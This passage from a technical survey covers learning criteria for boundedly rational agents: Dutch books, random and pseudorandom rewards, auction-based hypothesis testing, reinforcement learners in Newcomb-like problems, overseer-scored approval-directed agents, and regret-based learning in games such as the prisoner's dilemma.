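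The theorem gives the agent some protection against Dutch books. Suppose a bookmaker offers a set of bets in each round that together lose the agent 0.1 whatever happens. The agent ends the round with a guaranteed 0.5 if it declines and 0.4 if it accepts, so the share of rounds in which it accepts must tend to zero. The agent doesn't have to work out why the bets lose money. The same reasoning applies to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent poorer, as long as the whole series takes place within one round.

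The bookmaker can make unlimited profits from a BRIA, because the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis "accept, and expect 1" and loses 0.1 on every test. If it runs these tests in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on, it has lost 100 after a million rounds, and the total keeps growing even though the average loss per round tends to zero. A logical inductor has stronger protection, because no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk.

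### Lotteries

In Theorem 8, the environment draws the reward of a_t independently in each round from a distribution with mean μ_t, which an efficient program can calculate. With probability 1, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of μ_t in the limit.

The proof uses the hypothesis "take a_t, and expect μ_t − ε". The promised reward is slightly below μ_t, just as it had to be slightly below 1/2 for the digit bets. By the law of large numbers, a long series of tests will confirm this hypothesis, however small ε is.

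Suppose the agent can spin a wheel with ten equal sectors or take a sure 0.45. The number of sectors that pay 1 changes from round to round, and the others pay nothing. An efficient program can count the paying sectors and identify the option with the higher mean, so the theorem applies to that option. The agent must learn to spin when at least five sectors pay and to take the 0.45 otherwise, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It ends up choosing as an expected utility maximizer would, although the criterion isn't defined in terms of expected utility.

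The agent doesn't need to know the mean in advance. If a coin pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.7, unknown to the agent, the class contains the hypothesis "take the coin, and expect 0.69", along with similar hypotheses for other amounts. The agent has to reject the hypotheses that overestimate the reward and match the rest.

### Rewards that only look random

The digits of π are not random draws, so Theorem 8 doesn't cover them. Theorem 4 instead requires only that the rewards be unpredictable to programs with limited time. Roughly, no such program can pick out in advance a series of rounds in which the rewards are better or worse than usual.

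Let S be an infinite set of rounds, and suppose a program that runs in time O(h(t)) can decide whether round t belongs to S from the information available at that time. Let n_T be the number of rounds in S up to round T. The rewards y_t are random with means μ_t if, for every such set,

(1/n_T) Σ (y_t − μ_t) → 0 as T grows,

where the sum runs over the rounds in S up to T. This is a version of a definition named after Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church. The formula that Oesterheld and colleagues print omits the division by n_T, but their explanation and proof both use the average. Without the division, even fair coin tosses would fail the test, because their total deviation from the mean swings ever more widely.

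The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is not random with mean 1/2, because a program can select the even rounds and get only 1s. Whether a sequence counts as random also depends on how much time the programs have. The 2^t-th binary digits of π fail the test once programs have enough time to calculate them. They would also fail if the description of the options revealed the digits, since a program may use any information available in the round.

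Suppose the agent runs in time O(h(t)), and the rewards of a_t, in the rounds where the agent takes it, are random in this sense with efficiently computable means μ_t. Then, by Theorem 4, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of μ_t. The agent decides which hypotheses it is testing before it receives each reward, so a program can pick out, within the time limit, the rounds that test any one hypothesis. The rewards in those rounds must therefore match the means on average, so the record of the hypothesis "take a_t, and expect μ_t − ε" again keeps rising.

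The rewards have to be unpredictable to the agent as well as to its hypotheses. This is a stronger requirement than unpredictability to the hypotheses alone, because a BRIA generally needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

### Turning a failing agent into a winning bettor

A test based on averages can miss some patterns. Suppose 1s outnumber 0s in a sequence by 1,000 after a million rounds and by 10,000 after a hundred million. The share of 1s tends to 1/2, but someone who bets €1 on a 1 in every round can keep getting richer.

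Claus-Peter Schnorr's work from 1971 led to a stricter definition in terms of betting. A bettor starts with €1 and can stake any part of its money on the next digit at even odds, but cannot borrow. If d(w) is its money after the digits w, then fair odds mean that

d(w) = ½ d(w0) + ½ d(w1),

where w0 and w1 are the same digits followed by a 0 or a 1. A sequence is Schnorr random, as Oesterheld and colleagues use the term, if no betting program within the time limit can make its money grow without bound.

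By Theorem 9, if the rewards of a_t are Schnorr random 0s and 1s, the agent earns at least 1/2 on average in the limit. For the proof, suppose that the agent's average reward keeps falling below 1/2 by more than some fixed margin. Because the agent does not overestimate, its estimates must then also be too low in infinitely many rounds. In those rounds it rejects the hypothesis "take a_t, and expect 1/2 − ε" for some small ε. To justify these rejections, it needs tests in which the fraction of rewards equal to 1 is at most 1/2 − ε.

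A bettor can exploit those tests by running the agent's program and staking a small fixed share of its money on 0 whenever the agent tests the hypothesis. It doesn't bet otherwise. If 55% of the tests give a 0 and the bettor stakes 10% of its money each time, it turns €1 into about €150 after 1,000 tests, since 1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150. Its money grows without bound, so the rewards were not Schnorr random after all.

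### How long the agent may take

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. A BRIA may estimate 1 and earn 0 in each of its first trillion rounds, because changing finitely many rounds doesn't affect whether an agent meets the criterion.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why a guarantee about the limit is weak evidence of efficient learning unless it comes with a rate. A slow learner can appear fast by postponing long calculations until enough rounds have passed. For example, if a learner needs 2^n steps to learn from n rounds, it can wait until round 2^n. After a million rounds it has learned from only about 20 of them, yet its average regret can still tend to zero. Kosoy and Pathak therefore count a learner as efficient only if its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^a for some a < 1. The BRIA criterion has no such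 condition, and the auction similarly keeps its computing time low by admitting new hypotheses slowly.

For guaranteed rewards, however, we can calculate how long the agent may take to value them fully. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses wealth by winning, so its wealth is at least its total allowance. Once its total allowance reaches 1, it can bid its full promise in every round, and the agent's estimate is at least as high as that promise. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n, the third hypothesis's total allowance reaches 1 around round 4,550, and the fifth's after about 40 billion rounds.

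Random rewards make the wait harder to predict, because an honest hypothesis can go broke through bad luck. Suppose the second hypothesis on the list recommends an option whose reward is a binary digit of π. It promises 0.45, and the competing option has a certain reward of 0.4. When the hypothesis has saved just enough to outbid the 0.4, it pays everything it has. Half of the time the digit is 0, so it gets nothing back and, with the same allowances, can't outbid the 0.4 again until the round number is about five times as high.

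### Rare problems

An agent can also do badly forever on a kind of problem that becomes rare. Suppose that rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on offer a choice between 0.9 and 0.1, and that all other rounds offer only a sure 0.5. One hypothesis takes the 0.9 in those rounds and promises that reward. The agent must cover this hypothesis, so from some point on its estimate in those rounds is at least 0.9. But the criterion doesn't stop it from taking the 0.1 every time. If its estimate is 0.9, it then overestimates by 0.8 in each of those rounds. Only 1,000 of the first million rounds are of this kind, so the average overestimate is 0.0008 per round, and it keeps falling as they become rarer.

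The auction does better. With allowances of 1/(n·i²), its total overestimation after a million rounds is at most about 24. Once its estimates have reached the sure amounts, each choice of the 0.1 adds at least 0.8 to that total, so it can then choose the 0.1 only about 30 times. It may also choose the 0.1 in early rounds, while its estimates are too low.

Good results in one kind of round can also make up for bad results in another. Suppose that in even rounds the agent can predict something no hypothesis in its class can, so it earns 1 while estimating only 0.51. In odd rounds, it can then estimate 0.41 and choose an option worth 0 over a sure reward of 0.4. Its estimates average 0.46 and its rewards average 0.5, so it doesn't overestimate on average. The theorems don't rule this out because they guarantee the average over all rounds.

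### Who decides what counts as a test

The agent chooses its own tests but must declare them before it sees the reward. An agent that can predict the digits of π can still discredit any hypothesis that recommends them by testing it only when the digit is 0.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a binary digit of π and a sure 0.1, and that the agent can predict the digits but its hypotheses can't. The agent estimates 0.2 in every round. In one round out of eight, it takes a digit it knows is 1, without counting this as a test of any hypothesis. In nearly all the other rounds it takes the 0.1. It earns about 0.21 on average, so it doesn't overestimate. It rarely tests hypotheses that recommend the digit, and does so only when it knows the digit is 0. Every hypothesis that keeps promising more than 0.2 therefore earns much less in its tests than it promised.

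This agent meets the criterion, although always taking the digit would earn 0.5. By Theorem 4, an agent that couldn't predict the digits would have to earn at least 0.5, so greater computing power weakens the guarantee here. Low regret is the better standard in this problem because it rules out this agent, which earns about 0.29 less per round than the best fixed option.

The auction is less able to test selectively in this way, because every round that a hypothesis wins counts as a test of it, whether the result is good or bad. The auction also needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, so it has little extra ability to predict rewards.

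But tests can mislead even an agent that chooses them fairly, if rewards are different when it is testing. For example, an environment might read the agent's list of tests and offer two options. One always pays 0.3. The other pays 0 when the agent takes it as a test and 0.8 otherwise. An agent that runs the auction never sees the 0.8, because each of its choices tests the winning hypothesis, so it ends up earning 0.3. Another agent could estimate 0.79 for the second option, take it in nearly every round without declaring a test, and earn about 0.8. Both agents meet the criterion. Selective testing matters more in games, where it allows two such agents to settle on many different outcomes.

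### Promises compared with experts

The BRIA criterion can guarantee more than low regret when a learner has to combine simple rules. In the digit bets where the sure amount alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, accurate promises for "always the digit" and "always the sure amount" are enough for a BRIA to earn 0.55 on average in the long run. A low-regret learner with the same two rules as its experts has a benchmark of only 0.5.

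A low-regret learner can also reach 0.55 in the long run, but it needs a third expert that switches between the two rules at the right times. With these three experts, the algorithm Exp4 has expected regret of at most 210 over 10,000 rounds, so it earns at least about 0.529 per round on average. The BRIA criterion doesn't guarantee any particular reward by round 10,000.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that competing with the best policy in an infinite class is impossible in general. They also consider it hopeless for large finite classes, because regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. Regret does grow that fast when there are about as many options as policies, but with only two options, Exp4's regret bound grows much more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. A BRIA can cover an infinite class because the criterion requires the agent to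 deal with each hypothesis eventually, but not to have dealt with all of them by any one round.

### Values that no hypothesis can promise

The guarantees don't cover rewards that no hypothesis in the class can find. Suppose the options in round t are all the passwords of t digits, and one of them opens a safe containing a reward of 1. If no efficient program can work out the password, the agent may never earn anything. This is reasonable for a limited agent, but the guaranteed reward can be far below the best available one.

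Some questions can't serve as bets in this setting. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, observe that the logical questions in Oesterheld and colleagues' examples can all be settled by a fixed time, since the agent must receive its reward in the same round. A question about a digit of π meets this condition, but a claim of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …" may not, because there may be no finite calculation that confirms or refutes it.

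Checking such a claim over larger and larger finite ranges can be misleading. For example, it is false that some whole number is at least as large as every other. But the claim is true of the numbers up to 10, because 10 is the largest, and of the numbers up to any other limit. An agent rewarded for each successful check would learn to bet on the claim.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest betting on a game instead. A "verifier" who defends the claim names a finite set of candidates for x, and a "falsifier" answers with values of y, until only a finite calculation remains. In the example, the falsifier always wins by naming a larger number. As with logical inductors and BRIAs, the traders in this market are programs with limited time. But the price of the game need not equal anyone's probability that the claim is true, because it depends on whether the players can find good moves.

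A BRIA's estimates also don't have to behave like probabilities. Suppose that in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on, the agent's only option is a ticket on a remote decimal digit of π. Some tickets pay 1 if the digit is a 7, and others pay 1 if it is a 7 or an 8. The second kind is worth at least as much as the first, but the agent can estimate 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second forever, because these rounds are too rare to affect its average overestimation. A logical inductor's prices, by contrast, obey the laws of probability in the limit.

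Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also require such coherence. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA by combining a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom choices. This construction would connect the two theories, but it would not by itself make every BRIA's estimates coherent.

### Extending the auction to plans

The criterion applies to one decision at a time, and *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes what can go wrong when the auction sells whole plans. A bidder needs to control several steps in a row, because otherwise a rival can ruin a good plan by outbidding the bidder at one essential step. The auction could therefore sell a series of actions together with the later reward, but the designer must then decide whether the owner of a plan has to sell it when someone offers more than the owner paid.

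Suppose it does, and consider a plan with an expected reward of 10. A fair coin is tossed on the second day, and on the third day the plan pays 15 if the coin came up heads and 5 if it came up tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 on the first day. But a "hyena" can wait for the coin, then offer slightly more than 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The first bidder then gets about 10 from the hyena after heads and 5 from the plan after tails. That averages 7.5, so a bidder who paid 10 loses money on average.

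If the first bidder lowers its bid to 7.5, the problem remains, because the hyena then needs to offer only slightly more than 7.5. When the first bidder pays p, it gets back about p half of the time and 5 the other half, so it breaks even only at p = 5. A plan worth 10 may therefore lose the auction to an action worth 6.

If owners don't have to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can cheaply buy control of many future actions and use the steady income to keep better bidders out. Another remedy would let the first bidder make its bid depend on the coin, but that bidder would then have to track details that don't matter for choosing the plan. The post also considers a separate prediction market that supplies the bidders with beliefs. If that market is tied too closely to the auction, it may bring back the problem Garrabrant found in logical inductors, where nobody can profit by correcting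 a false belief about an action the agent never takes.

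## What do reward learners choose when the environment predicts them?

Decision theorists mostly agree that an agent in Newcomb's problem should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the agent's choice, so it recommends taking only box B. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. The choice can't change what is already in box B, so this theory recommends taking both boxes.

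Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the evidential value of option a as E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who choose a. The causal value is E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent choose a. Suppose a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, which lowers the evidential value of smoking. It doesn't lower the causal value, because making everyone stop smoking would prevent no cancer.

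A program that learns from rewards need not contain either formula. It may just average the rewards that followed its past choices. The theory its behaviour resembles then depends on how the environment predicts it.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each option. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines Newcomb-like decision processes, in which the reward can depend on the policy as well as on the option taken. These processes can have several states, and the policy can also affect how the agent moves between them, but most of the paper's examples have only one state.

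One motivating example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which. Careful days will probably go better, because the car has fewer accidents. But if all cars of that type always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of them, which makes the careful cars' trips slower and less safe. The daily experiment compares the two styles under the same reputation, so it can't measure the harm from a reputation for caution.

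Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the result of its random draw. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if that box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. On average, one-boxing therefore pays 10p and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, and the policy as a whole earns

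p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But an agent that always takes one box earns 10, while an agent that always takes both earns 5.

### Ratifiable policies

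Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimated value for each option and move it towards the reward whenever they take that option. An "ε-greedy" learner usually takes the option with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by taking another. A "softmax" learner takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the option's estimate and β is called the temperature. At a high temperature it takes all options about equally often, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the one with the highest estimate.

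If such a learner settles on a policy, the average reward of each option stops changing, and the learner's estimates approach those averages as long as it keeps exploring. If some option had a higher average reward than the ones it usually takes, the learner would find this out and change its policy. So any policy it settles on must take only the options with the highest average reward under that policy. Bell and colleagues call such a policy strongly ratifiable, after a philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the act it selects is still the best one given that decision.

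In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. Two-boxing looks better to the learner whatever its current policy, as it did to the inductor-based agent that had to explore. If the learner settles on a policy, it gets a reward of 5 when it could have had 10.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. All the options it takes with positive probability must have the same expected reward. A policy of always taking the same option satisfies this automatically, so a learner that is one-boxing when it stops exploring can keep one-boxing.

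The loss from settling on a ratifiable policy can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, option a₁ pays 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of taking a₁, and option a₂ always pays 1 less. The best policy takes a₁ with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But a₁ pays more than a₂ under every policy, and a learner that settles on always taking a₁ earns 1 − 25 = −24.

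### Learners that never settle

Ratifiability can also lead a learner to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts the agent will be tomorrow. The agent's reward is 10 if it survives and 0 if it dies. If it stays with probability p, the average reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5. A softmax learner can settle on it, but an ε-greedy learner can't, because it always favours one city.

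Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Without this continuity, there may be none. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie. Every policy then chooses Death's city at least half of the time, even though the other city is safe, so no policy is strongly ratifiable. Continuity is a reasonable assumption if the predictor has to estimate the agent's probabilities by running its program repeatedly, because a tiny change in the policy then hardly affects the prediction.

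Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. The Repellor Problem has three options arranged in a cycle. The reward for each option is the probability of the next one, plus a bonus proportional to the option's own probability. The bonus is positive only while all three probabilities are above 1/4. The only ratifiable policy takes each option with probability 1/3. But if the probabilities drift to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner then takes the most frequent option even more often, moving further from equal probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that explores forever while its temperature falls to zero almost surely never settles in this problem.

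Their simulations show both outcomes. In one variant of Death in Damascus, the reward for dying in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of about 6.7. It is also the only ratifiable policy. Softmax learners reliably found this policy within 5,000 rounds if their temperature fell slowly enough.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock would be best, since every round would be a draw, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. Playing each move with probability 1/3 is ratifiable and gives an average reward of −3. The simulated learners didn't settle on either strategy. The ε-greedy ones kept changing their favourite move, at longer and longer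 intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this continues forever, but they have no proof and show only five runs of each type of learner.

### How often a learner takes each option

Even if the policy never settles, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each option may converge. Bell and colleagues show that, for learners whose exploration fades, all options with a positive share in the limit must be equally good, each measured when the learner is certain to take it. If there are several such options, then whenever the learner is mainly taking one of them, some other option must be at least as good, because otherwise the learner would never switch away from it.

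An ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus can satisfy these conditions by spending half of its rounds in each city. Its choices then have the same overall frequencies as a series of coin tosses, but in any round it strongly favours one city, and Death knows which. With ε = 0.01, it earns about 0.2 per round, compared with 5 for coin tosses.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner can benefit from not settling on one option. Suppose an ε-greedy learner scores each option by its average reward so far, and has long been one-boxing with an average reward of about 10. The first time it explores two-boxing, it gets 15 because the predictor expected one-boxing. Two-boxing now has the higher average, so it becomes the learner's usual choice. But the predictor knows the new policy, so the next two rounds give the learner 5 each, and the average for two-boxing falls to 25/3, or about 8.3. The learner returns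 to one-boxing until further exploration raises the two-boxing average above 10 again.

This learner's policy keeps changing, so it doesn't have to be ratifiable. As exploration becomes rarer, the learner takes one box in almost every round and averages close to 10. A learner that starts out two-boxing gets only 5 per round and almost always gets nothing when it explores one-boxing, so it has no reason to change. The ratifiability theorem implies that a learner that keeps exploring will two-box if its policy settles, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle.

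### What the predictor tracks

Oesterheld and colleagues state that a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This follows from their theorem that a BRIA earns, on average in the limit, at least as much as any efficiently identifiable option guarantees. But whether one-boxing guarantees anything depends on what the predictor tracks.

Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's choice in every round, including choices made as tests. If we divide Bell and colleagues' rewards by 15 so that they lie between 0 and 1, one-boxing always yields 2/3 and two-boxing always yields 1/3. By the theorem, the agent's average reward must be at least 2/3 in the limit, so it must take one box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It also has to keep testing the hypothesis "take both boxes, and expect 1", which would be right if the agent could surprise the predictor.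 But each test yields only 1/3, which lowers the hypothesis's record by 2/3.

Now suppose the predictor knows only the probability p of one-boxing, and the agent makes each choice, tests included, by an independent random draw. The opaque box is then full with probability p, even when the agent one-boxes. Two-boxing yields an average reward of (1 + 2p)/3. If p stays fixed, tests will confirm any hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises slightly less than this, so the agent's estimate must be at least about (1 + 2p)/3. But the agent's average reward is only (1 + p)/3. It therefore overestimates unless p = 0, so it can settle only on two-boxing.

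Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA using an auction with no randomness, so a predictor that runs the agent's program can predict all its choices, including its tests. The agent then learns to one-box. If it instead decided when to test by flipping a coin that the predictor couldn't predict, it could settle only on two-boxing, which earns half as much reward as one-boxing. A predictor that relies on the agent's past habits causes the same problem even for a deterministic agent, because one unusual choice hardly changes those habits. A myopic agent will take the extra reward now and ignore the effect on later predictions.

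Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. They think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for computer programs. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code may be able to predict the probabilities of its actions without predicting each action.

### Simulations of standard learners

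In an earlier simulation, standard learners chose the equivalent of one box because the prediction depended on their actual choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) models a robot that decides whether to repair an underwater oil leak, with payoffs arranged as in Newcomb's problem. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and it has the higher expected reward if the prediction is right more than 75% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, two value-based learners learned to repair when the accuracy was well above 75% and not to repair when it was well below. Near 75%, one of them chose more or less at random. An exploratory repair had the same expected reward as a habitual one, so the learners could learn the true value of repairing by exploring.

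Exploration is less informative when the reward depends on what the agent would do in another situation. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that can run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do. In their Tempting Button problem, the agent sees a button in a quarter of the rounds and gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rounds there is no button, and the environment checks whether the agent would have pushed one. The reward is then −1 if it would have and 1 if not.

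An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 rounds. Whenever a button appeared, pushing it earned a higher reward than not pushing, and the algorithms observed nothing that connected their losses in the other rounds to pushing buttons.

A learner can avoid the problem by assigning values to whole policies. For example, it could take one box for 100 rounds and then both boxes for 100 rounds, and compare the average rewards of 10 and 5. Oesterheld showed in 2018 that a learner that does what has worked well in the past ends up following evidential decision theory. Albert and Heiner reached a similar result for evolution in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001). In their model, predictors can observe which type of player they face,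 and evolution favours one-boxers, who take their own predictability into account. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues found in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that an infra-Bayesian agent that knows the whole structure of the problem also one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough.

The learning rule can also lead an agent to two-box. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that if a learner compares its winnings with what the other choice would have paid, two-boxing will always seem better. Bell and colleagues mention methods that would avoid this in principle by learning to predict reward as a function of the policy, but they leave open how practical these methods are.

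### When an overseer keeps the score

An approval-directed agent receives its rewards from an overseer who scores each action by how much good it seems to have done. The agent uses one decision theory to choose the action with the best expected score, and the overseer may use another to calculate the score. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that what the overseer sees determines which theory governs the agent's choice.

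Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, the boxes hold the usual amounts, and the overseer scores the agent by estimating its winnings. If the overseer sees the money before scoring, the score equals the winnings whether the overseer uses causal or evidential decision theory. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory. A causal agent takes both boxes because it regards their contents as fixed, and an evidential agent takes one.

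If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, she has to infer the winnings. If she uses evidential decision theory, she scores one-boxing at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. If she uses causal decision theory, she assigns the same probability of a full box to both actions, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more. Either way, the agent's action alone determines the score, so causal and evidential agents agree on what each action will score, and both do what the overseer's theory recommends.

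Once the agent has taken one box, a causal overseer also believes that the box probably contained the million. If she gives the score she considers accurate, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers wrong. To train the agent to take both boxes, she has to give scores that she considers inaccurate.

Designers who want the agent's choices to follow the overseer's decision theory can have her score each action before she sees its results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. The analysis covers only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms.

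### Is two-boxing a mistake?

Alexander and colleagues hold that one-boxing is clearly the optimal strategy once Newcomb's problem is formally described in this way. A defender of two-boxing could reply that this compares policies, whereas the agent chooses an action after the prediction has been made. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Here, one-boxing wins by 10 to 5 if performance is the average reward of a policy that the predictor knows, but two-boxing wins by 5 in every round if performance is an action's reward compared with that of the alternative in the same round.

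In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends two-boxing with scenarios that could really happen. With the usual payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor could reach that accuracy using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the person choosing can think for as long as she likes, but her thinking cannot change what is inside.

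Neal reaches the opposite conclusion for a predictor that is almost always right. He thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the person couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore be the one that determines the prediction, so causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

Neal's case for two-boxing doesn't transfer easily to a reward learner. He assumes that people have no reason to influence later predictions, which probably means each person can face the problem only once. A learner faces it thousands of times, and in Bell and colleagues' version its policy helps determine every prediction. If an agent could choose its policy before the predictor acted, causal decision theory would recommend one-boxing, because that choice would cause the box to be full. A predictor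 that runs the agent's program is also closer to Neal's simulation than to his statistical predictor.

Evidential decision theory doesn't always favour one-boxing. If an agent knows its own inclinations well enough, its choice may give it no new evidence about the prediction. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this happens in some adequate models of deliberation, and that evidential decision theory then agrees with causal decision theory. Something similar happens when a learner explores at random and the predictor knows only its policy. Given the policy, the action it happens to pick is no evidence about whether the box is full, so both theories favour two-boxing in that round.

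The learner is therefore right that two-boxing earns more reward under its present policy. It makes a mistake only if it uses this fact to choose a policy. The makers of a self-driving car would make a similar mistake if they chose the car's driving policy using an experiment that never changed the car's reputation.

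## What happens when such learners play against each other?

In a game, each player's reward depends on what the others choose, so every learner is part of the environment that the others are learning about. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test case. Suppose two players meet in every round, and each gets one of these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
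| Player defects | 1 | 1/3 |

A player's maximin value is the highest reward that a single fixed option guarantees. Here it is 1/3, because defecting always yields at least that much and cooperating may yield nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, and the only one in a single round is for both to defect.

### Where low regret leads

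Learners with low regret need not reach a Nash equilibrium, but their play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be correlated. For example, when two drivers meet at a crossing, a driver who waits gets 1/2, and one who goes gets 1 if the other waits and 0 if both go. A traffic light picks one driver at random to go. The driver with the green light knows that the other will wait, and the one with the red light knows that the other will go, so neither gains by disobeying. Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each driver gets 3/4 on average. If each driver instead tossed a coin to decide whether to go, which is a Nash equilibrium of this game, each would average only 1/2.

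In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by ignoring the signals and always taking the same option. Low regret is almost the same condition. If every player's regret per round tends to zero, then after many rounds no player would have gained much per round by always taking the same option. The frequencies with which they have played each combination of options therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players don't need an outside signal such as a traffic light, because their shared history can correlate their choices.

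In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to defection. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a reward exactly 1/3 higher than cooperating, so a player that cooperates in a share f of the rounds has an average regret of f/3 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound on total regret is about 167, so it cooperates at most about 500 times on average.

A learner can have low regret and still make an obvious mistake. Suppose it takes option A in odd rounds and option B in even rounds, and gets 1/2 each time. Option C would have paid 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, while A would have paid nothing in even rounds and B nothing in odd rounds. Taking the same option in every round would have averaged at most 1/2, so the learner has no regret. But if it had taken C whenever it took A, it would have averaged 3/4.

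Swap regret measures such missed improvements. If c_t is the option taken in round t and xᵢ(t) the reward of option i, it is

max over φ of Σ [x_φ(c_t)(t) − x_c_t(t)],

where φ can be any rule that replaces each option with another or leaves it alone. When every player's swap regret per round tends to zero, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra reached correlated equilibria in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) with players who respond optimally to well-calibrated forecasts of each other's moves. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a simpler rule in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). A player sticks with its last option unless another would have paid more in the rounds where it took that option, and switches with a probability proportional to the difference.

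Keeping swap regret low used to take many rounds when there were many options. With K options, Blum and Mansour's 2007 method takes on the order of K ln K/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε, even if the learner sees the reward of every option. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, found methods that take a number of rounds that grows only as a power of ln K when ε is fixed. The exponent grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so the improvement is largest when there are very many options and a moderate error is acceptable. Both groups also proved that methods this fast cannot avoid some exponential dependence on 1/ε. Under bandit feedback, the learner still needs at least about K rounds to try every option.

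Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's behaviour doesn't depend on the other players' reward functions. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they showed that no uncoupled rule of smooth adjustment reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Some uncoupled rules can get close by random search, but that can take a very long time.

### Cooperation between boundedly rational inductive agents

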